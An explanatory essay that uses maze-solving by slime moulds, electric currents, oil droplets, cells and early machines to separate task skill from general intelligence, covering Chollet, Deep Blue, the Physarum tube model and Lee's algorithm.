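# Skill at one task and general intelligence: what slime moulds and specialised AI systems show

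## What is the difference between doing a task well, being useful and being intelligent?

Psychologists have used mazes to study intelligence for more than a century. In 1914 Stanley Porteus, who ran a special school in Melbourne, introduced a test in which a person traces a pencil line through printed mazes without crossing a wall or entering a dead end. Porteus started from the idea, as *Heritability and Longitudinal Stability of Planning and Behavioral Disinhibition* puts it, that planning is a key element of intelligent behaviour. Donald Hebb and Kenneth Williams followed in 1946 with a set of mazes for rats. Researchers have since found that much stranger things can get through a maze. A slime mould, which is a single cell with no brain or nerves, can find the shortest path. So can a small artificial neural network, a computer program that acquires its behaviour from examples instead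 of explicit instructions. Results like these invite a short argument:

- People need intelligence to solve mazes.
- This system solves mazes.
- So this system is intelligent.

Scientists do reason roughly like this, though usually from more than one feat. Kramar and Alim called the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* "the intelligent unicellular eukaryote" (a eukaryote is an organism whose cells have nuclei). *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* lists the kind of feats behind the name: the organism solves mazes, finds good solutions to the travelling-salesperson problem (the shortest round trip through a set of points) and forms networks that resemble the Tokyo subway. Nakagaki and colleagues, whose maze experiment set off most of this research, wrote more cautiously of "a primitive intelligence", according to Reid (2023) in *Thoughts from the forest floor*.

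*Physarum* is related to amoebas rather than to true moulds, which are fungi. In its feeding stage it is a plasmodium, a single bright yellow cell with millions of nuclei. The cell can spread over 900 square centimetres, about one and a half sheets of A4 paper. It creeps forward at up to 5 centimetres an hour behind a fan-shaped front, engulfing bacteria and yeasts. Behind the front is a network of tubes, through which the cell's contents stream back and forth every one to five minutes, carrying nutrients and chemical signals. Reid notes that a fragment removed from a plasmodium reorganises within minutes into an independent copy of the parent. A starving plasmodium produces spores, which hatch into free-living single cells that fuse to form a new plasmodium.

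### The missing premise

The argument about mazes works only if whatever solves a maze must use the abilities people use. Without that premise, the fact that people need intelligence to solve mazes has no bearing on slime moulds or programs. The same reasoning would show that a balloon at the top of a hill has legs, because people need legs to get there.

The more cautious claim that solving mazes is evidence of intelligence still needs a weaker form of the extra premise, that things without intelligence seldom solve mazes. If many of them do, a solved maze hardly changes the odds that its solver is intelligent.

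When a person plays chess well, we can infer something about their other abilities. The AI researcher Chollet explained why in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). No one is born knowing chess or with a predisposition for chess in particular, so a strong player must have acquired the game over a lifetime by using a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to many other things. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill at chess in some other way.

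Researchers once assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as human players to play chess well. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, listed the abilities that studies had found in human players: planning, evaluation, means-ends analysis (working out which steps would close the gap to a goal) and several kinds of learning. The assumption proved wrong in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through vast numbers of possible moves and replies. Chollet comments that chess does involve the abilities on Newell's list, but only when humans play it.

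Chollet also draws a stronger conclusion, that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. This depends on treating intelligence as the ability to acquire skills. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, saw the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs, and on that view Deep Blue might well have one small piece of intelligence. But the argument about mazes fails on either view, because two systems can get the same result by different means, and we can't tell from the result alone what else each of them can do.

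Even in people, skill at one task may be less closely linked to general intelligence than it seems. People find near-optimal answers to small travelling-salesperson puzzles on a flat page, apparently by eye. When asked for the longest route instead of the shortest, they do worse than the simple rule of going to the farthest remaining point each time. Chollet attributes this sort of unevenness to perceptual strategies that rely on brain systems evolved for two-dimensional navigation. A printed maze is also a two-dimensional navigation problem, so a person's success at it may come partly from those systems rather than from a general ability to plan.

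### Score, utility, skill, range and goals

The word "intelligent" tends to run together five things that are worth keeping apart.

- *Task score* is how well a system does on one defined task. A program that gets out of 90 mazes in a set of 100 scores 90 per cent, whether it worked out the routes or had them in memory from the start.
- *Task utility* is the value to someone of having the task done, whatever does it. A letter reaches the right house whether a clerk or a machine sorted it. Utility and score can come apart: a metal detector that beeps at ten bottle caps for every landmine has a poor score for accuracy, and people clearing a minefield would still want it.
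- *Skill* is a reliable ability to do one kind of task. A program with 100 stored routes has a perfect score on those 100 mazes and no skill at mazes, as anyone can find out by moving a few walls.
- *General intelligence* is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including new ones. Someone who moves to a country without knowing the language, and a month later has a flat and a job there, has shown a good deal of it.
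- Behaviour is *goal-directed* if it occurs because it leads to an outcome, and changes when the outcome or the route to it changes. A dog that finds the front gate shut will go round by the back to reach its bowl, and will stop making the trip once its owner has moved the bowl elsewhere.

A pocket calculator is useful and extremely skilled at arithmetic, but it can't do other kinds of task and it has no goal. If a shopkeeper types 91 instead of 19, the calculator adds up the wrong bill, because its output depends only on which keys are pressed, not on whether the customer pays the correct amount.

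A thermostat can do far less than a calculator, but there is a stronger case that it has a goal. It switches the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. The heating runs for longer if someone opens a window and stops sooner if someone turns the dial down. The thermostat's behaviour therefore changes with both the target and the obstacles to reaching it, though only along one dimension, temperature. It is debatable whether this is enough to count as having a goal, but if it is, the thermostat has one despite its very narrow range of abilities.

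A system could also, at least in principle, do many different things without pursuing a goal of its own. For example, a program might give good answers about law, cookery and engine repair whenever someone asks, without its answers varying with any outcome they might bring about. It could still be credited with an ability to reach goals, because the goals can belong to the user. The example doesn't depend on whether any existing chatbot fits this description, only on the description being coherent, which it seems to be. Knowing how many things a system can do therefore doesn't settle whether it pursues a goal, or vice versa.

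A system can be useful without being able to do many tasks or having a goal. If someone only wants a machine that plays chess, Chollet accepts that its score at chess is the right measure of success. That score is no longer enough when the system has to cope with situations its makers did not plan for, or when they hope to reuse it for something else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people. It argues that human abilities are not truly general, yet humanity is still quite useful, so AI need not be general to be powerful.

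### Where a skill comes from

Bats find insects by sonar, calculators do sums and guide dogs stop at kerbs. Evolution produced the bat's skill, engineers designed the calculator's, and trainers taught the dog. These different origins matter because the premise about mazes, when it holds for people, depends on how they acquire their skills.

Over many generations, bats that interpreted echoes well left more offspring, so no individual bat had to work out the method. A bat may be clever in other ways, but its sonar is weak evidence of that. When a skill is designed, the intelligence that went into the solution is the designer's. Chollet says a hand-written program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

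Training is harder to judge. It changes a system's later behaviour through repeated experience or examples, and a system that has learned one thing may or may not be able to learn others. Chollet gives the example of a kind of look-up table that stores a great many situations, each with a suitable action. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. Given unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game, and presumably any familiar style of maze. More examples would raise its score without making it better at anything else. Chollet says developers can in this sense "buy" skill, either with training data or with knowledge that they build in beforehand.

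Most skills come from more than one source. A guide dog's training builds on its evolved senses and interest in people, and a neural network's designers choose its structure and training examples. What we can infer about a system from a skill depends on how much of the work the system did itself and how much came from evolution, designers or a large number of examples.

### Narrow and general

AI researchers have long used the term "narrow AI" for skill without much range. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil applied it to systems that perform a specific, useful function that once required human intelligence, at human level or better, and called the opposite "strong AI". The AI researcher Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls finding this pair of terms unsatisfactory, partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Around 2002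 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing, and Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. It later emerged that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel liked that it echoed the g factor, the single factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs beat people at chess. He expected specialised systems to have many uses, but thought that further, profound issues would arise only with machines general enough to substitute for people in every area.

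Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that there is no natural line between narrow and general intelligence. A chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car cannot make a legal chess move, but people cannot sense electric fields in water either. Any system that uses information to reach goals will succeed in some situations, but no finite system will succeed in all of them. Generality is therefore a matter of degree along many dimensions, with no neutral way to weigh one kind of goal against another. This is a good reason to distrust a single number for general intelligence, but some comparisons are still reasonable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

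Language models have made the lack of an agreed measure more awkward. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the dispute over GPT-4, in which Bubeck and colleagues saw "sparks" of general intelligence because the model could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. It also reports that Morris and colleagues proposed rating depth (performance on particular tasks) separately from breadth. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) instead judges how narrow a system is by how often people must step in to adapt it when its context changes. By this measure, a system that needs a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten, however capable either is, and today's large models are mostly narrow. Breadth of subject matter and independence from human help are different quantities, so a model can be broad by the first and narrow by the second.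 One practical merit of counting interventions is that a system can become less narrow without anyone revising the definition.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the related question of whether an agent that does very well on one problem is more intelligent than an agent that does well on a wide range of them. The agent with the wider range has more *general* intelligence, though the specialist may still be more useful.

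### Do the goalposts move?

AI researchers have complained for decades that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. In *CV*, a list of his own adages, the computer scientist Tesler gives an early version from about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Tesler had animals in mind as well as machines, though people usually misquote the line as a remark about artificial intelligence only. The historian Pamela McCorduck described many critics responding to each new program with "that's not thinking". Another writer, Reed, pointed out the double standard: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright."

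Critics may be changing the standard for intelligence each time a machine or an animal meets it, in which case nothing could ever qualify. Tesler thought that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they don't count anything a machine or an animal can do as intelligence. The history of chess fits this explanation, because the game lost its standing as a pinnacle of human intellect after machines had mastered it.

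Or perhaps the critics gave up chess as a test because they learned that their reason for using it was false. They had believed that good chess took planning, learning and the rest of Newell's list, but Deep Blue played good chess by brute search. Chollet favours this reading, and it answers Reed's complaint. Beating the champion would be good evidence that Reed was bright, because a person has to learn the game. Chollet thinks that complaints about moving goalposts confuse the intelligence of the researchers who wrote the program with that of the program itself.

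Both things happen, and we can often tell which. A critic who has learned something can name the ability that the task seemed to require and give evidence that the machine lacks it. That was easy with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Saying that the machine is "just computing" provides no such evidence, since a complete account of how a brain plays chess would also describe a mechanism. It is also harder to claim that a task never needed intelligence when one system succeeds at many unrelated tasks, including some that its makers did not foresee. Each success could rely on a separate shortcut, but the critic would then have to find those shortcuts.

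## How does a slime mould find the shortest path through a maze?

The slime mould in the best-known maze experiment found the shortest path by withdrawing from the rest of the maze, not by searching for a way out. It had already filled every corridor before any food was added.

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000), in *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, cut a maze out of plastic film and laid it on agar, a moist jelly. The plasmodium avoids dry plastic, so the film acted as walls. The researchers cut a growing tip from a large plasmodium into small pieces and placed them in the corridors, where they spread and fused into a single cell that filled the maze. They then put a block of agar containing ground oats at each end. After four hours, the parts of the cell in dead ends had shrunk, but tubes still ran along every route between the blocks. Four hours later, only a single thick tube remained,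 along the shortest route.

The maze had four possible routes because the path divided in two places, with two options at each. In one place the options were about 33 and 41 millimetres long, and the organism always used the shorter. In the other they were about 44 and 45 millimetres, and it used each about equally often, because the tubes meander enough to outweigh such a small difference. Whyte, in a science-fair guide also called *Maze-solving by an Amoeboid Organism*, counts 14 trials out of 19 that ended on one of the two shortest routes. A cell that settled on one of the four routes at random would do that about half the time, so the consistent choice of 33 millimetres over 41 is better evidence of skill than the 14 out of 19.

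Later accounts tend to simplify the result. In *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2011) write that the mould retracted to the shortest path in all the experiments. But in *Current reinforcement model reproduces center-in-center vein trajectory of Physarum polycephalum*, Akita, Schenz and colleagues (2017) report that when they repeated the work in the same maze, a tube often developed along a longer route. They also point out that the 33- and 41-millimetre options would be equally long for a tube that made right-angled turns, so the 33-millimetre option is shorter only because the tubes cut corners.

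Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth called what they had seen "cellular computation". People still argue over their remark about primitive intelligence, but the computation is easier to explain because biologists know a good deal about what happens inside the tubes.

### How flow reshapes the tubes

The wall of each tube contains actin and myosin, the proteins that make muscles contract. Putting together the accounts of Le Verge-Serandour and Alim (2023), in *Physarum polycephalum*, and of Reid, the process goes roughly like this:

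1. The tube walls squeeze and relax in a regular rhythm. The contractions travel through the cell as waves and drive the streaming of its contents.
2. Contact with food makes the nearby contractions faster and stronger, and softens the wall. A substance in the fluid, probably calcium or the energy-carrying molecule ATP, spreads the change to other parts of the cell as it travels.
3. More fluid passes through short, wide tubes than through long, narrow ones, because they resist it less.
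4. The moving fluid drags on the tube walls. After a delay, tubes with a lot of drag widen and tubes with little drag narrow.
5. A tube that has widened carries still more fluid, which leaves less for the others. They narrow further, and eventually the cell withdraws from them.

Each stretch of tube responds to the flow of fluid through it. That flow depends on the resistance of all the other tubes, so no part of the cell has to compare one route with another.

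Nakagaki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2004), in *Obtaining multiple separate food sources*, give two rules of thumb. Tubes with an open end tend to disappear, and when several tubes join the same two pieces of food, the longer ones tend to go. This matches the order of events in the maze in *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), a follow-up to the original experiment, where the dead ends shrank before the organism settled on the shortest tube. The 2004 paper also suggests how flow could build a tube. The fluid streams at about a millimetre a second, fast enough to stretch the surrounding material and line up its actin fibres, much as pulling a sheet of vinyl lines up its molecules.

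A short, thick tube suits a hungry cell with a limited amount of body. Nearly all of the cell can sit on the food and absorb it, while the tube keeps the two halves in contact and carries nutrients and signals between them. Thickness helps a great deal because flow increases with the fourth power of a tube's width, so under the same pressure one tube carries as much as sixteen tubes of the same length and half the width. When food is plentiful, the cell first withdraws to the shortest path and then splits in two, with one piece on each block of food.

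### A model of the tubes

Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*, turned the idea into equations by treating the plasmodium as a network of pipes. If a pipe has length L and the pressures at its two ends are p₁ and p₂, the flow through it is

Q = D(p₁ − p₂)/L

where D measures how easily fluid passes through the pipe, leaving its length aside. D increases with the fourth power of the pipe's radius. One food source feeds a fixed amount of fluid into the network and the other drains the same amount out. At every other junction, as much fluid leaves as arrives. These conditions are enough to work out the flow in every pipe. Each pipe then changes according to a second rule, which in its simplest form is

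dD/dt = |Q| − D

The left-hand side is the rate at which D changes. On the right, |Q| is the amount of flow regardless of direction, and it widens the pipe. The −D term narrows every pipe unless there is enough flow to keep it open. Fluid can't flow through a dead end, so Q is zero there and the pipe keeps narrowing.

Suppose two pipes join the same two food sources, one of length 1 and the other of length 2. Both start with D = 1, and the total flow is 1. The pressure difference is the same for both, so the short pipe carries twice as much fluid as the long one, 2/3 against 1/3. By the second rule, D in the short pipe changes at a rate of 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, and in the long pipe at 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. Both get narrower at first, because a total flow of 1 can't sustain two pipes of that width. But the long one narrows twice as fast, which diverts more of the flow into the short one. Following the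 equations forward gives these values:

| Time | D, short pipe | D, long pipe | Share of flow in short pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | over 99% |

In one unit of time, a pipe with no flow would lose about 63 per cent of its D. The short pipe's D falls to a low of 0.8, when the long pipe's is down to 0.4. The short pipe then recovers towards 1, while the long pipe vanishes.

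If both pipes were twice as long, the fluid would divide between them in the same proportions, since only the ratio of their lengths matters. Real plasmodia behave the same way. Reid describes an experiment by Mori and Koaze in which the organism could join two pieces of food by a short or a long route around a circular arena. It preferred the short route in arenas of different sizes, which suggests that it responds to the ratio of the lengths and not to the difference in millimetres. Reid likens this to Weber's law, a regularity in how people and animals judge differences in magnitude. Le Verge-Serandour and Alim think the physics of flow explains it in the slime mould.

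A maze is harder to analyse than two pipes, partly because the flow in a connecting pipe can reverse as others narrow. When Tero and colleagues simulated their model, it always ended on the shortest path, but simulations can't cover every maze. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that the model does this for all networks and for any starting values of D above zero. If one path is shorter than every other, D tends to 1 along that path and to 0 everywhere else. If several paths tie for shortest, the flow ends up on those.

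The proof relies on a quantity that keeps falling until the network stops changing. Its main part is the total amount of pipe, measured as length times D, divided by the capacity of the network's tightest bottleneck. Since the quantity can't fall below zero, the network must approach a state in which flow and D match in every pipe. A further step shows that the surviving pipes lie on a shortest path. The authors say they found the quantity by studying parallel pipes, running many simulations and guessing.

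The theorem applies to the equations, though, and the organism is less reliable. Miyaji, Ohnishi and colleagues note in *Failure to the shortest path decision of an adaptive transport network* (2008) that the mould sometimes makes mistakes in the laboratory that the simplest model can't make. *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics* (2020), a mathematical paper, says that the model captures "at best" parts of the mould's behaviour.

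Akita and colleagues found that the simplest rule takes an impractically long time to choose between routes of nearly equal length, while real plasmodia choose faster. The model fits better if the widening term is |Q| raised to the power 1.33. This strengthens the feedback and speeds up the choice, but the model now sometimes settles on a longer tube because it started out wider. For two pipes, the equations imply that this will happen when one pipe is 2 per cent longer than the other and starts slightly more than 2 per cent wider. That may be why the organism used the 44- and 45-millimetre options about equally often.

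### From one path to a network

With more than two pieces of food, the best network is less clear. Suppose there is food at each corner of an equilateral triangle. The shortest network connecting the corners has three tubes that meet in the middle, but a break in any tube cuts off a corner. Tubes along all three sides would keep all the corners connected after any single break, but need about 73 per cent more tube. Nakagaki, Kobayashi and colleagues ran this experiment 50 times. The plasmodium produced something close to the shortest network in 26 per cent of cases, something close to the triangle in 20 per cent and a combination of the two in 22 per cent. The rest took various other forms.

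The slime mould also limits its exposure to strong light, which harms it. When researchers lit up part of the space between two pieces of food, the connecting tube bent so that more of its length lay in the dark. Brighter light made the tube bend more. Reid compares the tube's shape to the path of a light ray passing from one material into another.

In 2010 Tero, Nakagaki and others placed the plasmodium on a map of the Tokyo area, with food in the positions of railway stations. It spread over the map and then thinned out over about 26 hours, leaving a network comparable to the real railway in efficiency, total length and resistance to breaks. The resemblance grew stronger when the researchers added barriers to represent the terrain, according to Scientific American's *Slime mold validates efficiency of Tokyo rail network*. This is impressive for a single cell, but the plasmodium was only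 connecting points that people had already chosen.

The pipe model must be changed to produce networks like this, because a steady flow between two fixed points leaves only one path. Researchers instead randomly varied which two food sources fed and drained the network. A tube that is idle one moment may carry a lot of fluid the next, so some of the spare connections survive.

The organism did less well on a much larger maze. Reid and Beekman (2013), in *Solving the Towers of Hanoi*, based the maze on a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each arrangement of the discs became a junction, and each legal move became a corridor. The maze consisted of this map for three discs, joined to its mirror image. According to Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, it has 32,678 routes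 from end to end, only two of which are the shortest.

As in the original experiment, the plasmodium filled the maze before Reid and Beekman added food at both ends. Some of the resulting networks contained a shortest path, but most did not. The researchers then cut the main connection and opened a new corridor elsewhere. This time every plasmodium built a network that included a shortest path.

The plasmodium's improvement on the second puzzle isn't clear evidence of learning, because the layout had changed. Beekman and Latty suggest that it improved by avoiding its own slime. A plasmodium leaves slime wherever it goes and prefers to move onto clean ground. Its first network was usually too long, so avoiding the old route made it more likely to find a shorter one. Reid also points out that researchers have never given a plasmodium the same labyrinth twice, so the maze experiments can't show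 whether it gets better with practice.

### Finding food without filling the maze

A slime mould that already fills every corridor of a maze doesn't have to explore it. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) compare this to giving a robot a map. If the slime mould instead starts away from the food, it has to search for it.

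In *Slime mould solves maze in one pass ... assisted by gradient of chemo-attractants*, Adamatzky (2011) tested this by filling the channels of plastic toy mazes with agar and coating the tops of the walls with lip balm to stop the plasmodium from climbing over. Adamatzky put the plasmodium in an outer channel and an oat flake in the central chamber. Chemicals from the oat spread through the agar, forming a concentration gradient that the plasmodium could follow to the oat. It reached the oat in all 35 runs, usually by a route close to the shortest, but sometimes by the longest one available. Because the chemicals spread through the maze, the plasmodium did not have to explore it and only had to follow the gradient, which some non-living maze solvers can also do.

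Following a gradient fails when the direct way to the food is blocked. Roboticists test for this by placing a U-shaped barrier between a robot and its goal, with the open side facing the robot. A robot that always heads for the goal gets stuck in the U. To get out, it must move away from the goal for a while, which is much easier if it has some record of where it has been.

Reid and colleagues thought the plasmodium's slime trail might serve as such a record. They first offered a plasmodium a Y-shaped piece of agar with the same food at the end of each arm and old slime on one arm. It took the clean arm in 39 out of 40 trials. When both arms had slime, it still crossed the slime and showed no preference.

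They then put a U-shaped piece of acetate film on the agar between a small plasmodium and a well of glucose solution. The glucose could diffuse through the agar underneath, but the plasmodium would not cross the dry film. On clean agar, 23 of 24 plasmodia reached the glucose within 120 hours. On agar that other plasmodia had already coated with slime, only 8 of 24 did. The coating hid each plasmodium's own trail, and on average these plasmodia spent almost ten times as long going over ground they had already covered.

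The slime coating might have caused this in another way, for example by masking the glucose or slowing the cell down. To check, the researchers repeated the test without the barrier. All but one plasmodium on each surface reached the glucose, and the coating made no detectable difference to their speed or the time they took. The trail therefore seems to work as a very limited memory outside the body. It records that a plasmodium has been somewhere, but not whether the place led anywhere useful.

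Reid describes experiments by Smith-Ferguson and colleagues, who compared plasmodia on clean and slime-coated agar in several layouts. Being able to detect their own trails helped the plasmodia get around scattered obstacles and through a simple labyrinth with two decision points, but not through a labyrinth with three decision points and several long dead ends. A plasmodium that had gone down a dead end was slow to come back, because the way out lay across its own slime.

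## What else can solve a maze, and what does that say about the test?

Electric currents, glowing gas and drops of oil can also solve mazes, and the case for their having minds is even weaker than it is for a slime mould. The easiest way to understand how they do it is to start with a method that an engineer wrote for computers.

### Numbering a maze

Lee (1961), in *An Algorithm for Path Connections and Its Applications*, set out a procedure that a computer could use to plan wiring diagrams and find routes. For a maze drawn on a grid, it goes like this:

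1. Write 0 on the exit.
2. Write 1 on every open square next to the exit, then 2 on every unnumbered open square next to a 1, and so on until the open squares run out. Walls get no number.
3. Go to the start, and keep moving to the neighbouring square with the lowest number.

In this small maze the black squares are walls:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 (start) | ■ | ■ | ■ | 2 |
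| 5 | ■ | 3 | ■ | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 (exit) |

The square above the start is a 7 and the one below is a 5, so the route goes down and then along the bottom row, reaching the exit in six steps. Going round the top would take eight. The route passes a dead end halfway along the bottom row but doesn't enter it, because the dead end is a 3 and the next square is a 1.

The method always finds a shortest route to the exit. Every square except the exit got its number from a neighbour numbered one lower, so there is always a lower number to move to. Neighbouring numbers never differ by more than one, so getting from a square numbered 6 to the exit takes at least six steps.

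Numbering the squares is nearly all the work of solving the maze. Once they are numbered, anything that can compare the numbers on neighbouring squares will find the way from any starting point, without knowing anything else about the maze. In *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts*, Adamatzky (2018) calls these two steps mapping and tracing, and describes tracing as easy.

Lee ran a version of the procedure on an IBM 704 computer and noticed an unexpected, though remote, connection with the physics of light. The numbers spread through the corridors rather like a wave, so something physical spreading through the maze might be able to replace the computer.

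### Gradients in place of numbers

In *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm*, Adamatzky (2016) surveyed twelve laboratory devices, two of which used slime mould. Adamatzky proposes that a gradient in each device takes the place of Lee's numbers, and that something then moves along the gradient. A maze packed with hard balls illustrates how matter can do this. If you push more balls in at the entrance, only those on routes leading out move, because those in the dead ends have nowhere to go. Four of the devices, with figures from the survey, show the range.

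**Glowing helium.** In *Glow discharge in microfluidic chips for visible analog computing* (2002), Reyes, Ghanem and colleagues filled a maze of channels with helium. The channels were etched in glass and a quarter of a millimetre wide. When the team applied up to 30,000 volts between the start and the destination, the gas lit up along the shortest path, and the path was visible in 500 milliseconds. Physics Today's *Solving mazes with glowing plasma* (2014) reports that another group later did this with air and a few thousand volts, in a maze with movable walls.

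The physicist Simon Ayrinhac made a maze 10 centimetres square from copper tracks on a circuit board and passed a current of 2.4 amperes through it. The copper along the shortest path became about 10 °C warmer, and an infrared camera showed the route. Some current also takes longer paths, as the builder of a similar foil maze acknowledges in *Brian Haidet Puts Electricity to Work Finding the Shortest Route*. If one track is twice as long as another between the same two points, it carries half the current. But heating depends on the square of the current, so each centimetre of the longer track gets only a quarter of the heat, and the infrared image makes the current look more confined to the shortest path than it is.

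An oil droplet can solve a maze. In *Maze solving by chemotactic droplets*, Lagzi and colleagues (2010) filled a maze 16 millimetres across with an alkaline solution and put a block of acid-soaked jelly at the exit. Within about 40 seconds, the acid had created an acidity gradient through the channels. They then placed a droplet containing a fatty acid at the start. The fatty acid leaks out and lowers the surface tension of the liquid, but less where the liquid is more acidic. The surface therefore pulls harder on the side of the droplet facing the exit, and the droplet moves that way.

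**Epithelial cells**, which line the surfaces of the body and its organs, move towards higher concentrations of epidermal growth factor, a protein they also consume. In *Epithelial cell guidance by self-generated EGF gradients*, Scherber, Aranyosi and colleagues (2012) spread the protein evenly through mazes less than half a millimetre across, so there was no gradient to begin with. A cell at the entrance used up the protein around it. The dead ends held little protein and soon ran low, but the exit opened onto a large supply, so more kept arriving from that direction. Over several hours, the cell followed the resulting gradient along the shortest path to the exit.

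Tweedy and colleagues (2020) showed in *Seeing around corners* that amoebas can do the same on a larger scale. The team built more than 100 tiny mazes, including a copy of the hedge maze at Hampton Court, and the longest took the amoebas about two hours. According to Live Science's *Cells solved Henry VIII's infamous hedge maze by 'seeing around corners'*, the team had to abandon a copy of the maze at Traquair House in Scotland because the amoebas kept dying before they got out.

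A gradient helps solve a maze only if it follows the corridors. Lee's numbers go round walls, as does acid in a channel with solid sides. *“Self-Assisted” Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments* (2011) describes a simulated maze in which the chemical signal passes straight through the walls. A cell that follows this signal exactly can get stuck, like the robot in the U-shaped barrier.

### Searching from inside

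In the early 1950s the mathematician Claude Shannon built a mechanical mouse called Theseus at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The mouse was a magnet with copper whiskers, and machinery under the floor dragged it through the maze. When the whiskers touched a wall, the machinery tried another direction. Electrical switches stored the direction in which the mouse had last left each square. According to Cyberneticzoo's *1952 – “Theseus” Maze-Solving Mouse*, Theseus took two minutes to learn a maze and then 12 to 15 seconds to run it again.

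On the second run, Theseus only had to follow a stored direction from each square to the next, which is as easy as walking down Lee's numbers. It had spent the rest of the two minutes finding those directions from inside the maze. At the start of the small maze above, someone looking at the whole grid can compare both routes before taking a step, but someone standing in the maze sees only two openings, one up and one down, and has to try one of them. If they choose wrong, they have to walk there and back, and they need some way to avoid repeating the mistake.

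A current or a spreading chemical doesn't have to explore the corridors one at a time, because it enters them all at once. The slime mould in the original maze experiment had the same advantage, since it filled the maze beforehand. Among psychologists' maze tests, Porteus's printed mazes show a person the whole layout, while Hebb and Williams's rats had to find their way from inside. An animal's result on one kind of maze may therefore be poor evidence of how it would do on the other.

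Searching from inside needn't take much intelligence either. If all the walls connect to the outer wall, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get from the entrance to an exit on the other side without remembering anything. For other mazes, the nineteenth-century French engineer Trémaux devised a rule for marking passages when entering and leaving them that always leads to the exit. The mazes in many animal experiments are easier still. Adamatzky points out that most reports of ants, bees and worms solving mazes involve a single T- or Y-shaped junction, where a coin toss would be right half the time.

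### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

Popular Science's *Droplet Of Oil Navigates a Maze As Well As a Lab Rat* begins, "Successfully navigating a complex maze is the basic lab test for intelligence." By that test, the droplet and Ayrinhac's copper tracks would be intelligent. It seems much more reasonable to give up the test than to call them intelligent.

The droplet gets through the maze by following the acid, which takes no ability that would help it elsewhere. Without the acid, it would have no route to follow, however often it had been through the maze before. So a test that a droplet or an electric current can pass cannot by itself separate intelligent solvers from unintelligent ones. This conclusion applies to mazes with a voltage or a chemical source at the exit, not to a wooden rat maze, which a current can't get through.

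Animals can also fail the test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Adamatzky tried to lead young leeches through a water-filled maze, but they showed no attraction to fresh blood more than 5 centimetres away. When he put the warm tip of a soldering iron in the central chamber instead, the leech escaped from the maze in half of the trials. The leeches did worse than copper tracks, even though leeches have a nervous system. They may not have detected the blood or the heat, or may have moved towards something else.

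Psychologists faced the problem of reading too much into behaviour long before the maze experiments with oil. In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan argued that we shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one can explain what it did, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. Morgan's dog, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head through the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn this by pushing his head through one gap after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then gradually wasting less time on the other gaps. A visitor who hadn't seen Tony learn the trick might have thought that he understood latches.

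Morgan's canon doesn't show that the higher explanation is false, and a researcher who relies on it too heavily will miss real abilities. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't apply when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher ability. It works best as a reason to look for an experiment in which the two explanations predict different results.

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, became the standard example of such an experiment. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and a committee that investigated in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans got nearly all of them wrong. Questioners had been unknowingly leaning forward a little to watch the hoof, then raising their heads slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started and stopped tapping in response to these movements.

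Hans had an impressive skill at reading people. Ordinary questions couldn't reveal this, because the questioner's movement always accompanied the right answer. A maze with a gradient has the same flaw, because the way out is also the way up the gradient. To find out whether a solver depends on the gradient, an experimenter has to separate the two, for instance by removing the gradient or letting the chemical leak through the walls.

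### How alike are the solvers?

A slime mould and an electric current can solve the same maze by different means, just as a person and a slime mould can, so their shared success doesn't show that the mould is merely a circuit. The claim that the mould and the current share a method needs its own evidence, and Adamatzky presents it as speculation. According to the survey's title, all twelve devices use the Lee algorithm, but according to its introduction, most do.

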